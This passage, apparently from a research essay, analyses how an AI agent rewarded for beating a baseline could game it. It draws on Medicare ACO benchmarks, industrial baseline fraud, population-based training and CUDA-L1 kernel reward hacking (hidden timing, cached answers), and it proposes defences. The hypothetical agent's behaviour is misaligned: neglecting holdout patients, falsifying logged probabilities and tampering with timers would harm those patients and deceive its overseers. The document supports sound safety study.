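Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the same amount for every action has no net effect. Thomas and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* that a baseline that varies with the action can't be moved outside the sum, so it can bias training. They show how to remove the bias by adding the baseline back later in the calculation.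 The health service couldn't use this correction, because it doesn't know how many holdout admissions each booking causes.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a training baseline is not part of the reward. This distinction matters a lot when effects are slow. Suppose January's bookings cause extra admissions in the holdout in June. A training baseline for June affects only how the algorithm evaluates June's actions. But if the reward includes the holdout's June admissions, training counts them towards the long-run result of January's bookings and makes such bookings more likely.

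### Incentives and side effects

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to check for this problem before launch. The operator draws a diagram of what causes what. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. For the clinics, the path is:

bookings → nurses available to the holdout → holdout admissions → reward

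The incentive disappears if the operator removes any one of these arrows. The operator needs to know the causal links to use this check, and it shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

Removing the last arrow wouldn't necessarily protect the holdout. An agent rewarded only for low admissions among its own patients might still take nurses from other clinics because its patients need them. Everitt and colleagues count this as a side effect, not an incentive to control the holdout's admissions. If equally good nurses became available elsewhere at the same price, an agent that only needed nurses would have no reason to prefer the holdout's, while an agent rewarded for the gap between the groups would keep taking nurses from the holdout.

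### Choosing patients to improve the score

An agent can also raise its score by choosing whom to treat, without changing anyone's baseline. Wang and colleagues model this with a regulator that chooses how to reward a hospital and a hospital that chooses the treatment rule that maximizes its reward. Regret is the total benefit of the best possible rule minus that of the rule the hospital chooses.

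Suppose a hospital can operate on any of 300 patients, 100 of each type:

| Patients | Survivors without the operation | Survivors with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 95 | 94 | −1 |
| Middling | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| Sick | 40 | 55 | +15 |

The best rule is to operate on the middling and the sick, which saves 23 lives. What the hospital actually does depends on the reward:

| Reward | Patients treated | Lives saved | Regret |
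|---|---|---|---|
| Average survival of treated patients | Healthy | −1 | 24 |
| Average effect on treated patients | Sick | 15 | 8 |
| Total effect | Middling and sick | 23 | 0 |

Rewarding average survival ignores what would have happened without the operation. If none of the sick patients would have survived without it, instead of 40, the hospital would still treat only the healthy, and its regret would be 64 instead of 24. Wang and colleagues prove that this regret can be arbitrarily large if there is no limit on how good or bad untreated outcomes can be. (With 300 patients and survival as the outcome, there is a limit.)

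Rewarding the hospital for the average effect on the treated subtracts a baseline, so the hospital no longer gains by operating on patients whom the operation harms. Its regret therefore can't exceed the 23 lives that the best rule would save. But treating the middling patients as well as the sick would lower the average effect from 15 to 11.5, so the hospital treats only the sick.

Rewarding the total effect removes this problem because every patient who benefits adds to the score. In the formula, Tᵢ is 1 if the hospital treats patient i and 0 if not, Yᵢ is the patient's outcome, and μ̂₀(Xᵢ) is the estimated outcome without treatment for someone with characteristics Xᵢ:

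total effect = Σᵢ (Yᵢ − μ̂₀(Xᵢ)) Tᵢ

If the estimates are unbiased, the expected score is the number of survivors among all 300 patients minus the 215 who would survive if the hospital treated nobody. The hospital can't change the 215, so it scores best by maximising survival, and its regret is zero.

Wang and colleagues also used data on 7,264 patients from a stroke trial to calculate how many a reward-maximising provider would give high doses of heparin, a blood thinner, in addition to aspirin. The provider would add heparin for one patient if rewarded on either average, and for 1,360 if rewarded on the total effect. These figures depend on the researchers' regression model of each patient's outcomes, so they show what the rewards encourage, not what real hospitals do.

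### When the agent knows more than the operator

The zero-regret result also requires the regulator to have all the patient information that the hospital uses to choose whom to treat. Suppose the regulator's records don't distinguish middling patients from sick ones, so it gives both a baseline of 60, the average of 80 and 40. This estimate is unbiased for the combined group. But every 100 middling patients treated add 88 − 60 = 28 to the score, while every 100 sick patients treated subtract 5. The hospital therefore operates only on middling patients, saves 8 lives instead of 23, and reports that it saved 28.

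Wang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most twice the average error that the missing information causes in patients' baselines. Here the errors are 20 per 100 for both the middling and the sick, so the limit is 80 lives, far above the actual regret of 15. In the stroke data, a regulator that knew only the average untreated outcome would have led the provider to do more harm than good overall. Adding age and sex to the regulator's information made the result slightly worse, so a more detailed baseline isn't always safer.

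The hospital has even more control if the regulator estimates the baseline from the patients the hospital chose not to treat. By leaving only sick patients untreated, it can lower the baseline for the combined group to 40. The middling patients then appear to gain 88 − 40 = 48 lives per 100 instead of 8. Wang and colleagues show that such selection can't move the baseline outside the range of the patients' true untreated outcomes, here 40 to 80, and they use this to derive a weaker limit on regret.

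All of these results assume no interference, so the hospital can choose among the figures for untreated patients but can't change them. The scheduling agent can change them by taking nurses away from untreated patients. Survival among the untreated sick patients could then fall from 40 to 30, which is outside the range. Rewarding the total effect wouldn't prevent this, because the lower figure would make every treated sick patient count for more. The agent would therefore gain most from moving nurses when it treats many patients.

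### What an agent could influence in each method

All four main methods estimate the baseline from data that an agent might be able to change. The last column of this table uses the earlier examples to show how much one extra admission adds to measured impact:

| Method | What the agent could influence | Gain per extra admission |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Staff, prices and care at the holdout clinics | 1 |
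| Difference-in-differences | Its own region before the launch; the comparison region afterwards | 1 in either case |
| Synthetic control | Its own region before the launch; the donors afterwards; which regions remain untreated | 1 before the launch; the donor's weight afterwards, such as 0.6 for region A |
| Off-policy evaluation | Outcomes of the patients it doesn't call; what the log records | 3 for an uncalled patient |

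If the agent is already at work before the launch, for example in a pilot, it can affect its own baseline. Suppose it neglects patients in the year before the launch and its region starts at 23 admissions instead of 22. Difference-in-differences then gives an impact of 3 instead of 2, if admissions later fall to 19 as before. Synthetic control gives the same answer, because it matches the 23 by giving more weight to donor B, which has more admissions. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies a similar strategy. A regulator offers people an incentive to choose a sustainable option and bases its size on an estimate of each person's preferences. People can shift the estimate by pretending to have different preferences, but they lose something by pretending. The scheduling agent would lose nothing by a year of neglect if its reward doesn't cover that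 year.

For synthetic control, the agent might also influence which donors are available. Ngo and colleagues use recommendations to create donors, but an agent that advises clinics on whether to sign up could remove donors by recruiting the clinics that would have been hardest to outperform.

Off-policy evaluation can reward an agent more for an extra admission than for preventing one. In the earlier example, each uncalled patient counts four times in the estimate for the old scheduler. One extra admission among the uncalled patients therefore adds 4 to the baseline and 1 to the observed total, which raises the agent's estimated reduction in admissions by 3. Preventing an admission among the called patients raises it by only 0.75, because the observed total falls by 1 and the baseline falls by 0.25. Helping an uncalled patient stay out of hospital lowers it by 3.

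A log creates a further risk because the agent may write it. An agent that records its own actions and their probabilities can raise the baseline by misreporting them, whereas it can raise a baseline drawn from hospital records only by affecting real patients. For example, if the agent called a patient with probability 0.8 but records 0.4, the weight of her admission doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

An agent can also gain by worsening its baseline through early signals, shared training data and the wider environment. If the reward depends on how many patients take their medication, the agent gains when fewer holdout patients take theirs. If the old scheduler learns from the agent's records, the agent gains by making those records less informative. If the agent scores itself against a new holdout every few years, it gains when patients and doctors become so dependent on it that they can no longer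 manage without it.

### Selection without a plan

An agent could worsen its baseline deliberately, but training can also favour this behaviour when no agent plans it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if a learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way.

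They tested this with a simple game in which cooperating costs a learner 0.5 points now but gives it 1 extra point in the next round. They trained the learners to maximize only their score in the current round, so the learners should not have cooperated. With an ordinary training algorithm, they almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners then often cooperated. Learners that happened to cooperate in one round scored higher in the next, so the selection step copied them.

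Cooperation does no harm in this game, but the result is worrying because selection favoured learners that improved their own future conditions, although nobody had trained them to look ahead. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs even without selection, because cooperation and good conditions tend to occur together when a learner usually repeats its last action.

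In a simulated news service, population-based training improved the accuracy of recommendations sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Because the researchers built these environments to let learners influence their own future inputs, the results show that selection can find such opportunities, but not how often it does so in real products.

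A health service could run the same kind of selection without noticing. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the agent in separate regions and keeps the one with the largest measured impact. The versions differ in how well they care for patients, with a standard deviation of 0.5 admissions per 100, and in how many admissions they add to the holdout, with a standard deviation of 1 per 100. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the winner's measured impact will be about 2.1 admissions per 100 above average. About 1.7 of that will come from extra admissions in the holdout and 0.4 from better care. Choosing the version whose own patients had the fewest admissions would have gained about 0.9 from better care.

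None of the 20 versions needs to know that a holdout exists. One might prefer experienced nurses, who happen to work at the holdout clinics. Someone reading its reasoning would find no plan to take nurses from those clinics, but holdout patients would be harmed as much as if there had been one.

Slow feedback makes it hard for an individual agent to learn diversion by trial and error, because the holdout's admissions rise long after the bookings that caused them. The delay matters less when selecting the version with the highest measured impact, which takes only one comparison at the end of each trial. But selection can't favour diversion if all 20 versions book nurses in the same way. Even then, an agent that knows how the service calculates its reward could work out diversion by reasoning, without having tried it.

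## Recorded cases of manipulated baselines

Some organisations are already paid based on the gap between an estimated baseline and an observed outcome, and a few have found ways to manipulate the baseline. The best data come from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

### Medicare's accountable care organisations

An accountable care organisation (ACO) is a group of doctors and hospitals that takes responsibility for the cost and quality of care for an assigned set of patients. Medicare still pays the members for each service, but it also sets a benchmark for what the patients' care should cost. If the care costs less, the ACO receives a share of the difference. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for the US Congress, reports that the largest ACO program, the Medicare Shared Savings Program, had about 11 million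 patients in 2023 (CBO 2024). The ACO's share ranged from 40% to 75% in 2024.

Cappello (2025), in *Participation and Spending in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, sets out the benchmark formula. For a new ACO, Medicare starts with what the same kind of patients cost in the three years before it joined:

first benchmark = 0.6 × (last year) + 0.3 × (the year before) + 0.1 × (the year before that)

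When the contract ends, Medicare "rebases" the benchmark, using the ACO's own spending during the contract:

next benchmark = (1 − λ) × h + λ × r

Here h is the ACO's average spending in the last three years of the old contract, r is average spending in its region adjusted for patients' health, and λ is the weight on r. Medicare also updates the benchmark each year for changes in prices and patients' health.

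Suppose an ACO's patients would cost $10,000 each without the programme, and the ACO lowers the cost to $9,500 and keeps it there. If it receives half the savings, it earns $250 per patient per year. If λ is zero, the next benchmark is $9,500 and the ACO earns nothing more, although its patients still cost $500 less than they would have without the programme. The ACO's own success has lowered the baseline, which should have stayed at $10,000. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

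The ratchet can make a saving worthless to the ACO that achieves it. If an ACO cuts spending by $300 per patient for one year, it earns $150 immediately. But if that year counts towards rebasing, the next benchmark falls by $100, which costs the ACO $50 in every year of the next contract.

| Contracts | Year of the cut | Bonus that year | Later bonuses lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, λ = 0 | Any | $150 | $150 | $0 |
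| Five years, λ = 0 | First or second | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| Five years, λ = 0 | Third to fifth | $150 | $250 | −$100 |
| Five years, λ = 0.5 | Third to fifth | $150 | $125 | $25 |

These figures assume the ACO renews its contract and earns a bonus every year. They also leave out the fees its members lose by providing less care.

### What ACOs did in the years that don't count

ACO contracts lasted three years until 2019, when Medicare began to offer five-year ones. Only the last three years of a five-year contract count towards the next benchmark. Some ACOs had also extended a three-year contract by a year, so its first year didn't count either. Cappello used both rules to test whether ACOs save more when saving doesn't lower their next benchmark.

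The outcome was the savings rate, which is the gap between the benchmark and spending as a share of the benchmark. It averaged 2.3% across 4,519 yearly results from 2013 to 2022. In the first two years of a five-year contract, it was 0.94 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 1.4), a difference equal to about 40% of the average. For the extended contracts the difference was 1.8 points, but ACOs chose whether to extend, which makes that figure less reliable.

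The pattern fits the ratchet, but the estimate has weaknesses. It relies on comparing each ACO with itself in other years. Without that comparison, the estimate drops to 0.34 points and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Cappello attributes this to permanent differences between ACOs that hide the effect, which is plausible. A harder problem is that the favourable years come at the start of a contract, just after the benchmark has changed. The regional weight increases from one contract to the next, so an ACO with low spending for its region may get a higher benchmark, which raises its savings rate even if its spending doesn't change. For an ACO that began a five-year contract in 2019, the data include only two of the three years that count, so much of the comparison is with years under older benchmarks. Rebasing on an ACO's past savings has the opposite effect, because it lowers the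 new benchmark. The study is also a job-market paper, and it uses a two-way fixed-effects regression, which can mislead when effects build up over time.

Cappello also fitted a model of how ACOs choose their effort. It predicts that Medicare would spend $104 (about 1%) less per patient if an ACO's spending no longer directly affected its own future benchmarks. The model assumes that ACOs plan ahead and never save money by lowering quality.

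Holding back savings is milder than harming a comparison group, but a scheduling agent could face the same incentive to hold back. Suppose the health service resets the agent's baseline every two years to its own patients' recent admissions. An agent that brings admissions down from 19 to 17 would start the next period with a baseline of 17 and get no credit for keeping them there. It would score better if it left some avoidable admissions to prevent later. A randomised holdout group doesn't create this incentive, since the agent's past success doesn't lower the group's admissions.

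### Raising the benchmark

An ACO can also raise its benchmark before a contract starts. *Avoiding Unintended Incentives In ACO Payment Models* (Douven, McGuire and McWilliams, 2015) points out that the weight of 0.6 on the final year before the contract gives ACOs a reason to spend more in that year. The Incidental Economist's *ACO payment issues and alternatives* quotes their estimate that each extra dollar would return between $1.48 and $1.90 during the contract. The estimate is calculated from the rules at the time and doesn't show that any ACO did this. Equal weights at later renewals, as in Cappello's formula, weaken the incentive but don't remove it.

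An easier way to manipulate a baseline is to change the records used to adjust it. In 2021, Medicare raised an accountable care organization's (ACO's) benchmark by up to 3% if its patients' risk scores rose, and those scores depend on the diagnoses that doctors record. *Benchmark incentives for accountable care organizations* (Serna and Stensland, 2021), a presentation to the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, warned that this rewards more thorough coding of the same patients. The 3% limit is larger than the average savings rate of 2.3%, so in principle an ACO could earn a typical bonus without changing anyone's care. An AI agent that writes the notes used to adjust its own baseline would have a similar opportunity.

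### The regional average

Medicare began to mix regional spending into ACO benchmarks in 2017 to weaken the ratchet. But RTI's *Redesigning ACO Benchmark Policy* explains that ACOs with a large share of the regional market are still penalised when they save, because regional spending includes spending on their own patients.

Suppose an ACO treats 40% of its region's patients, every patient costs $10,000, and the ACO cuts the cost of its own patients by $500 each. The regional average falls by $200. If the benchmark follows the regional average, it also falls by $200, and the measured saving is $300 per patient. Under this rule, the ACO would also gain from anything that raised costs among the other 60% of patients. CBO also notes that providers may be able to avoid patients who cost more than the risk adjustment predicts, or refer them elsewhere. Moving such a patient to a neighbouring practice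 would lower the ACO's average cost and leave the regional average unchanged.

The regional average creates a second problem because joining is voluntary. An ACO that already spent less than its regional average gets a benchmark above its normal spending and can earn a bonus without changing anything. Cappello reports that once the regional adjustment applied, ACOs that gained from it had about 70% lower odds of leaving the programme than those that lost. CBO cites a study that found a shift towards lower-spending entrants after the change.

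Even so, the change may have done little to favour efficient ACOs. *Accountable Care Organization Efficiency on Entry and Shared Savings Bonuses* (Srivastava, Shay and colleagues, 2026) covers 402 ACOs that stayed for at least four years. Before 2017, 43.8% of the least efficient quarter earned a bonus, compared with 24.4% of the most efficient quarter. Afterwards the figures were 60.7% and 45.2%. The gap narrowed by 3.9 percentage points, but the confidence interval, from a widening of 14.9 points to a narrowing of 22.7, is too wide to settle the question. The gap alone also doesn't show that the benchmarks were unfair, because inefficient ACOs have more waste to cut.

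### Savings against a benchmark and savings against a comparison group

CBO describes the benchmarks as a way to meet policy goals, such as attracting providers, rather than as counterfactual baselines. It gives more weight to studies that compare ACO patients with similar patients elsewhere, which generally found small net savings for Medicare. Serna and Stensland thought that the programme had probably saved more than it paid out in bonuses between 2012 and 2016, but that a sharp rise in bonuses made net savings unlikely in 2019 and 2020. An operator can likewise reward an agent against one baseline and judge its impact against another. Comparing the two baselines then shows how far the first has drifted, provided that the agent can't influence both.

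The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has since made part of the benchmark independent of ACOs' spending during a contract. It now projects the growth of Medicare spending at the start of each contract and keeps that projection fixed until the contract ends. The projection is one part of a three-way blend, and the other parts still follow observed spending. If the projection has a third of the weight and regional spending has the rest, the $500 saving in the earlier example lowers the benchmark by $133 instead of $200. CMS still rebases the benchmark at the end of the contract, so an ACO's own savings can still lower its next benchmark.

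Serna and Stensland had discussed going further, with a trend set in advance and no rebasing, so that ACOs could keep earning from savings they had already made. But the projection has to be reasonable several years ahead. If it is too high for some ACOs and too low for others, those with generous benchmarks will stay and the rest will leave. They also considered a three-year gap between the years that set a benchmark and the contract it applies to, but concluded that this would only delay the ratchet.

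### Electricity, waste gas and forests

Regulators have penalised companies for manipulating baselines in the electricity market. Grid operators pay some customers to use less power than usual, measured against a baseline estimated from each customer's recent use. In 2013, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found that Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, had inflated its baseline. The mill normally generated some of its own electricity. According to the commission, it ran its generator less and bought more from the grid while the grid operator was setting the baseline, then went back to normal and collected payments for a reduction that hadn't happened. Days with an accepted offer didn't count towards later baselines, so the mill could preserve the inflated figure by making an offer every day. The commission imposed a $5 million penalty, which Lincoln contested. Rumford Paper,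 another Maine mill, settled a similar case for $10 million plus repayment of about $2.8 million.

The mills manipulated their baseline, as the scheduling agent would if it neglected patients in the year before its launch. They didn't have to harm anyone else's electricity supply, because the baseline was based on their own past.

Some chemical plants increased the pollution that they were earning credits to destroy. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and a tonne of it warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, plants could earn carbon credits for destroying it:

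credits = (waste gas produced − waste gas released) × warming effect

The formula assumes that without the scheme, a plant would have produced the same amount of waste gas and released it all, so a plant could raise its baseline by producing more. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) reports that the Russian projects destroying these two waste gases raised waste production to unprecedented levels once extra waste earned extra credits. Destroying the extra gas prevented the direct damage, but buyers could use the credits to justify real emissions elsewhere.

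Forest-carbon projects sell credits for trees that would otherwise have been cut down. Their baseline is a forecast of deforestation without the project. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) built synthetic controls for 26 project sites in six countries. They found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that those that had achieved much less than they claimed. Verra, which certifies such credits, disputed the findings, arguing that the synthetic controls did not represent conditions in the project areas.

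Even if West and colleagues are right, their results don't show that anyone manipulated a forecast. The gap between the forecast and the synthetic control would be the same whether a developer chose a pessimistic reference area to earn more credits or made an honest forecast before a new policy slowed deforestation everywhere.

### Learners that make their own targets easier

Learning systems can change the conditions of their own test without reading any rules, unlike these organisations, which all had people who could read them. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game about cooperating with one's future self. They also built an even simpler test, in which a learner has no inputs and only has to predict two random numbers each round.

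Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero for both has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. One that always predicts zero for the first number and slightly more than 0.5 for the second has an error of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25, because its less accurate prediction of the second number makes the first number completely predictable.

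With ordinary training, the learner almost never used this opportunity, because each training step reduces the error in the current round, where a prediction above 0.5 only makes the error larger. Population-based training often led learners to use it. Krueger and colleagues found this more often with larger populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that finds it by chance, and with more frequent copying.

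Control experiments supported two explanations for why learners failed the tests. The first is that selection may cover a longer period than training does, so it counts the later benefit of an earlier sacrifice. But learners also failed when selection took place after every round, which leaves no time for a later benefit. The second explanation is that these failures may come from the same correlation that led Q-learning to cooperate, since a learner that predicts more than 0.5 now probably did so in the last round too and already has the easier target.

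The second one matters for an operator who hopes short evaluations will prevent manipulation. Suppose the health service compares 20 versions of its agent on one month's results. A version that has been taking nurses from the holdout for a year will look good that month, even though that month's bookings have had no time to affect admissions.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which runs several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each one to a different copy after every round. If a learner sacrifices accuracy to make the next target easier, the competitor that takes its place benefits instead, so selection no longer favours learners that do this.

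In both simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated with their future selves up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping didn't work in the simulated news service, where each recommendation increased users' interest in its topic and users who liked what they saw came back more often. It may have failed because most learners pushed users in similar directions, so a learner moving to a new copy found users whom its predecessors had already made predictable. The researchers concluded that such environments need a different remedy.

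For the clinics, the service could move each version of the agent to a new region every month. Extra holdout admissions six months after a diversion would then raise another version's score, but so would the delayed benefits of good care. Context swapping prevents selection on any slow effect, whether harmful or useful, so it suits a system that should be judged only on immediate results. A version could still gain from harm to the holdout that appeared within the month.

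### Programs scored on their speed relative to a reference

Agents that write fast code offer the clearest recent evidence of AI systems raising a relative score without improving the real outcome. The code consists of kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model to write kernels that do the same job as a reference program in less time, with this reward:

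speedup = (reference program's time) / (new program's time)

The baseline is the reference program's running time. In an early version of the training, the overall speedup was 18-fold, but entirely artificial. Of 250 programs, 82 did part of their work where the timer didn't measure it, so the timer stopped before they had finished. Other programs postponed the calculation until after the timing, shrank the task, or returned stored answers from earlier runs. Li and colleagues write that they could not anticipate such exploits and discovered them only during training. After they corrected the timing and added other checks, the average speedup was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold.

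All of these tricks made the new program's time look shorter, and none of them slowed the reference program, which can produce the same score. If both programs take 10 milliseconds, an agent can report a tenfold speedup by hiding 9 milliseconds of its own time or by delaying the reference until it takes 100. Hiding time is tampering with measurement, as an agent in the clinics would be doing if it kept its own patients' admissions out of the records. Delaying the reference worsens the comparison, as would taking nurses from the holdout. The two problems need different remedies, because a better timer can't fix a reference program that really has slowed down.

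A developer can also report a larger speedup without cheating, by comparing only against an easy baseline. On the 50 tasks based on complete machine-learning models, CUDA-L1's average speedup was 2.96 times over the default reference but only 1.62 times over the same reference code with one of the standard automatic optimisations.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's set of 235 kernel problems, replaces the usual software comparison with a fixed scale. A program scores 0.5 if it matches a baseline published with the benchmark and 1 if it reaches the shortest time theoretically possible on the hardware. An agent can't move either point by slowing down another program, but it can still tamper with the measurement of its own result. When Lin and colleagues ran their own optimising agent on the problems, their checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions for trying to game the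 evaluation.

The 14.5% is the share of all submissions that a checking system flagged, while CUDA-L1's 33% (82 of 250) is the share of programs that used one particular loophole before anyone had closed it. The two figures aren't comparable, and neither is an estimate of how often agents cheat in general.

### AI agents and holdout groups

There appears to be no documented case of a deployed AI agent deliberately harming a holdout group to raise its measured impact. The kernel-writing agents are the closest in one respect, as AI systems rewarded for beating a baseline, but they did not change the baseline. The paper mills and chemical plants changed their baselines, but people ran them, and each baseline was based on the facility's own behaviour. The French job-counselling programme made a comparison group worse off, but it was not rewarded for the gap between the groups.

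The lack of a recorded case is weak evidence that agents won't manipulate baselines. Few operators are known to reward an agent for the difference between its own group and a live holdout, so agents have had few opportunities. Operators could also miss harm to a holdout unless they have a third group that the agent can't reach, like the 0% areas in the French trial. Even then, they would need evidence about the agent's reasoning or training to show that it caused the harm deliberately.

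The kernel results shouldn't be applied directly to hospital admissions, mainly because feedback on admissions is much slower. CUDA-L1's training tested each program for 30 minutes, and a two-year trial lasts as long as about 35,000 such tests. ACOs are a closer comparison because they get a new benchmark only every three to five years. If Cappello's interpretation is right, they responded to the rules despite the slow feedback, because people can work out from a published formula which years count. An agent that knows its reward formula might do the same.

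## Baselines that the agent cannot move

The simplest way to prevent the agent from influencing a baseline is to fix the baseline before launch, but it then goes out of date. A live comparison group stays current, but the agent may be able to influence it.

### Fixed and live baselines

Suppose the health service fixes the baseline at 19 admissions per 100 patients, and a bad winter then adds 1.5 everywhere. The agent's patients have 18.5 admissions instead of 17, so the measured impact is 19 − 18.5 = 0.5. A live holdout would have 20.5 admissions and give the true figure of 2. If the winter is normal but the agent takes the holdout's nurses, the holdout also has 20.5 admissions, and this time the fixed baseline is right:

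| | Agent's patients | Holdout | Impact against a fixed 19 | Impact against the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal winter | 17 | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad winter | 18.5 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Normal winter, agent takes nurses | 17 | 20.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

An outdated baseline distorts measurement more than incentives, because a bad winter lowers every version's score equally if the service compares them over the same period. The service could therefore reward the agent against the fixed baseline of 19 and use a live group only to report the agent's impact. But if managers use the reported impact to decide which version to keep, that figure becomes a reward too.

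The service could also fix a formula instead of a number. If each extra flu case per 100 people nationwide added 0.5 admissions in past winters, three extra cases per 100 would raise the baseline from 19 to 20.5. Medicare fixes its projected spending trend in a similar way. A formula covers only causes somebody thought of in advance, so it would miss the effect of a new drug.

An earlier trial's untreated patients can also supply the baseline, even if the trial tested a different treatment, as Wang and colleagues point out. These patients must include every kind of patient the agent serves, and similar patients must have the same average outcomes without treatment in the trial and in the agent's setting. The second condition becomes less plausible as the trial ages.

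Researchers who penalise agents for side effects also have to choose a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) takes reward away from an agent when its environment departs from a baseline. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because eating it would be an irreversible change. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, it leaves the sushi alone. But with that second baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt puts it back afterwards, because the vase breaks in the baseline. The researchers avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and simulating what follows in each case. This is possible in a small grid world, but nobody can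 reliably simulate two years of hospital admissions.

### Comparison groups that are hard to influence

A live group can also be too broad or too distant for the agent to affect much. Companies choose between close and broad comparison groups when they pay chief executives for doing better than other firms. Comparing against close competitors removes more of the effect of luck, but those are also the firms a chief executive can most easily hurt, for example by cutting prices so far that everyone loses money.

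*Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion* (Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo, 2020) tested whether companies avoid basing pay on performance relative to other firms when managers could gain by harming those firms. It studied illegal cartels, whose members agree to compete less aggressively. Cartel members were about 60% more likely than other firms to use relative pay, and those that used it chose more similar firms for the comparison. In the year a cartel ended, a member was about five times as likely as usual to drop relative pay. There was no such pattern for pay measured against a broad index such as the S&P 500, which one firm can hardly move.

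Firms don't join cartels at random, so the 60% could partly reflect other differences. The break-ups are better evidence because the authorities decide when they happen, though a firm that has just been punished may have other reasons to change its pay plans. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* also found that companies were more likely to judge executives against the whole market than against their own industry.

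For the clinics, a national average would be hard to move. If the holdout region has 1% of the country's patients, 1.5 extra admissions per 100 there raise the average by only 0.015. But local events would no longer cancel out. A flu outbreak that adds 1 admission per 100 in the agent's region would cut the agent's measured impact from 2 to 1.

### Separate nurses and secret holdouts

If the holdout has its own nurses, as in a clustered trial, the agent can't book them, but staffing is less flexible. Suppose each group needs 50 visits a day on average and requests arrive independently. To meet demand on 95% of days, a shared pool needs capacity for about 116 visits, while two separate pools need about 123 between them, or 6% more. Even with separate pools, the agent could still affect the holdout by bidding up the rate for temporary nurses, and the old scheduler could still learn from the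 agent's records.

Hiding the holdout from the agent makes harming it less profitable. In the earlier example with 9,000 patients in the agent's group and 1,000 in the holdout, an hour of diversion earned the agent 0.15 per 100 and an hour of better care only 0.011. Now suppose a lottery leaves 10,000 patients without the agent, and the service secretly picks 1,000 of them as the holdout. Only a tenth of the harm falls on the holdout on average, so the expected gain from diversion is:

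expected gain per 100 = 100 × (extra admissions) / (patients who might be in the holdout) = 100 × 1.5 / 10,000 = 0.015

Diversion still pays more than better care. The service would need more than 13,500 possible holdout patients to reverse that.

Secrecy adds little if the service has hospital records for all 10,000 patients. The service could use all 10,000 as the holdout, which would give the agent the same expected gain and make the estimate more precise. Secrecy is more useful when measuring each patient is expensive, for instance when the outcome requires a blood test.

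The service can avoid leaks by choosing the comparison patients after the two years end. An operator could then keep drawing new groups until the agent looked good, so it should publish the selection rule in advance and have an outsider make a single draw. Synthetic control needs an extra step, because anyone with the pre-launch records can work out which donors will get the most weight. The service could pick one donor pool at random from several that fit about equally well, though it may not be the best one. The agent could still gain from something that harms every untreated patient, such as a rise in nurses' rates.

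A stricter form of hiding would keep the agent from knowing which patients it is treating. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) proposes tying rewards to events that an agent can't influence and can't tell apart from events it can influence. In a similar setup for the clinics, the agent would write plans for everyone, and separate software would carry them out for a random half. The agent couldn't write worse plans for the holdout without risking its own patients' care. But it couldn't know whether yesterday's call took place or what the patient said, so it would be a poor scheduler. Hiding works better for short, repeated tests. In NVIDIA's benchmark for graphics programs, Lin and colleagues found agents that stored an answer and returned it when the timer ran the same task again. Their software now shifts the data's memory address by 256 bytes on every run, so a program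 can't use the address to recognise a repeat.

### Rewarding the total over both groups

The service could reward the agent for low admissions in both groups combined, instead of subtracting the holdout's admissions. An hour of better care then raises the reward by 1, and an hour of diversion lowers it by 1.5. This penalizes every way of harming the holdout, including ones nobody has thought of.

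The total doesn't measure the agent's impact, so the service still has to compare the two groups for its reports. The total is also noisier, because a bad winter lowers it just as bad care would. Subtracting a distant region's admissions would remove the effect of a national flu season.

Rewarding the total also gives the agent a reason to help the holdout. If it passes useful advice to holdout patients, its reward rises while its measured impact falls. This ruins the baseline, so the service still has to keep the agent away from the holdout. The agent also loses no reward by harming patients outside both groups, so it could improve the total by taking nurses from a third region.

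### Checking the holdout against a distant group

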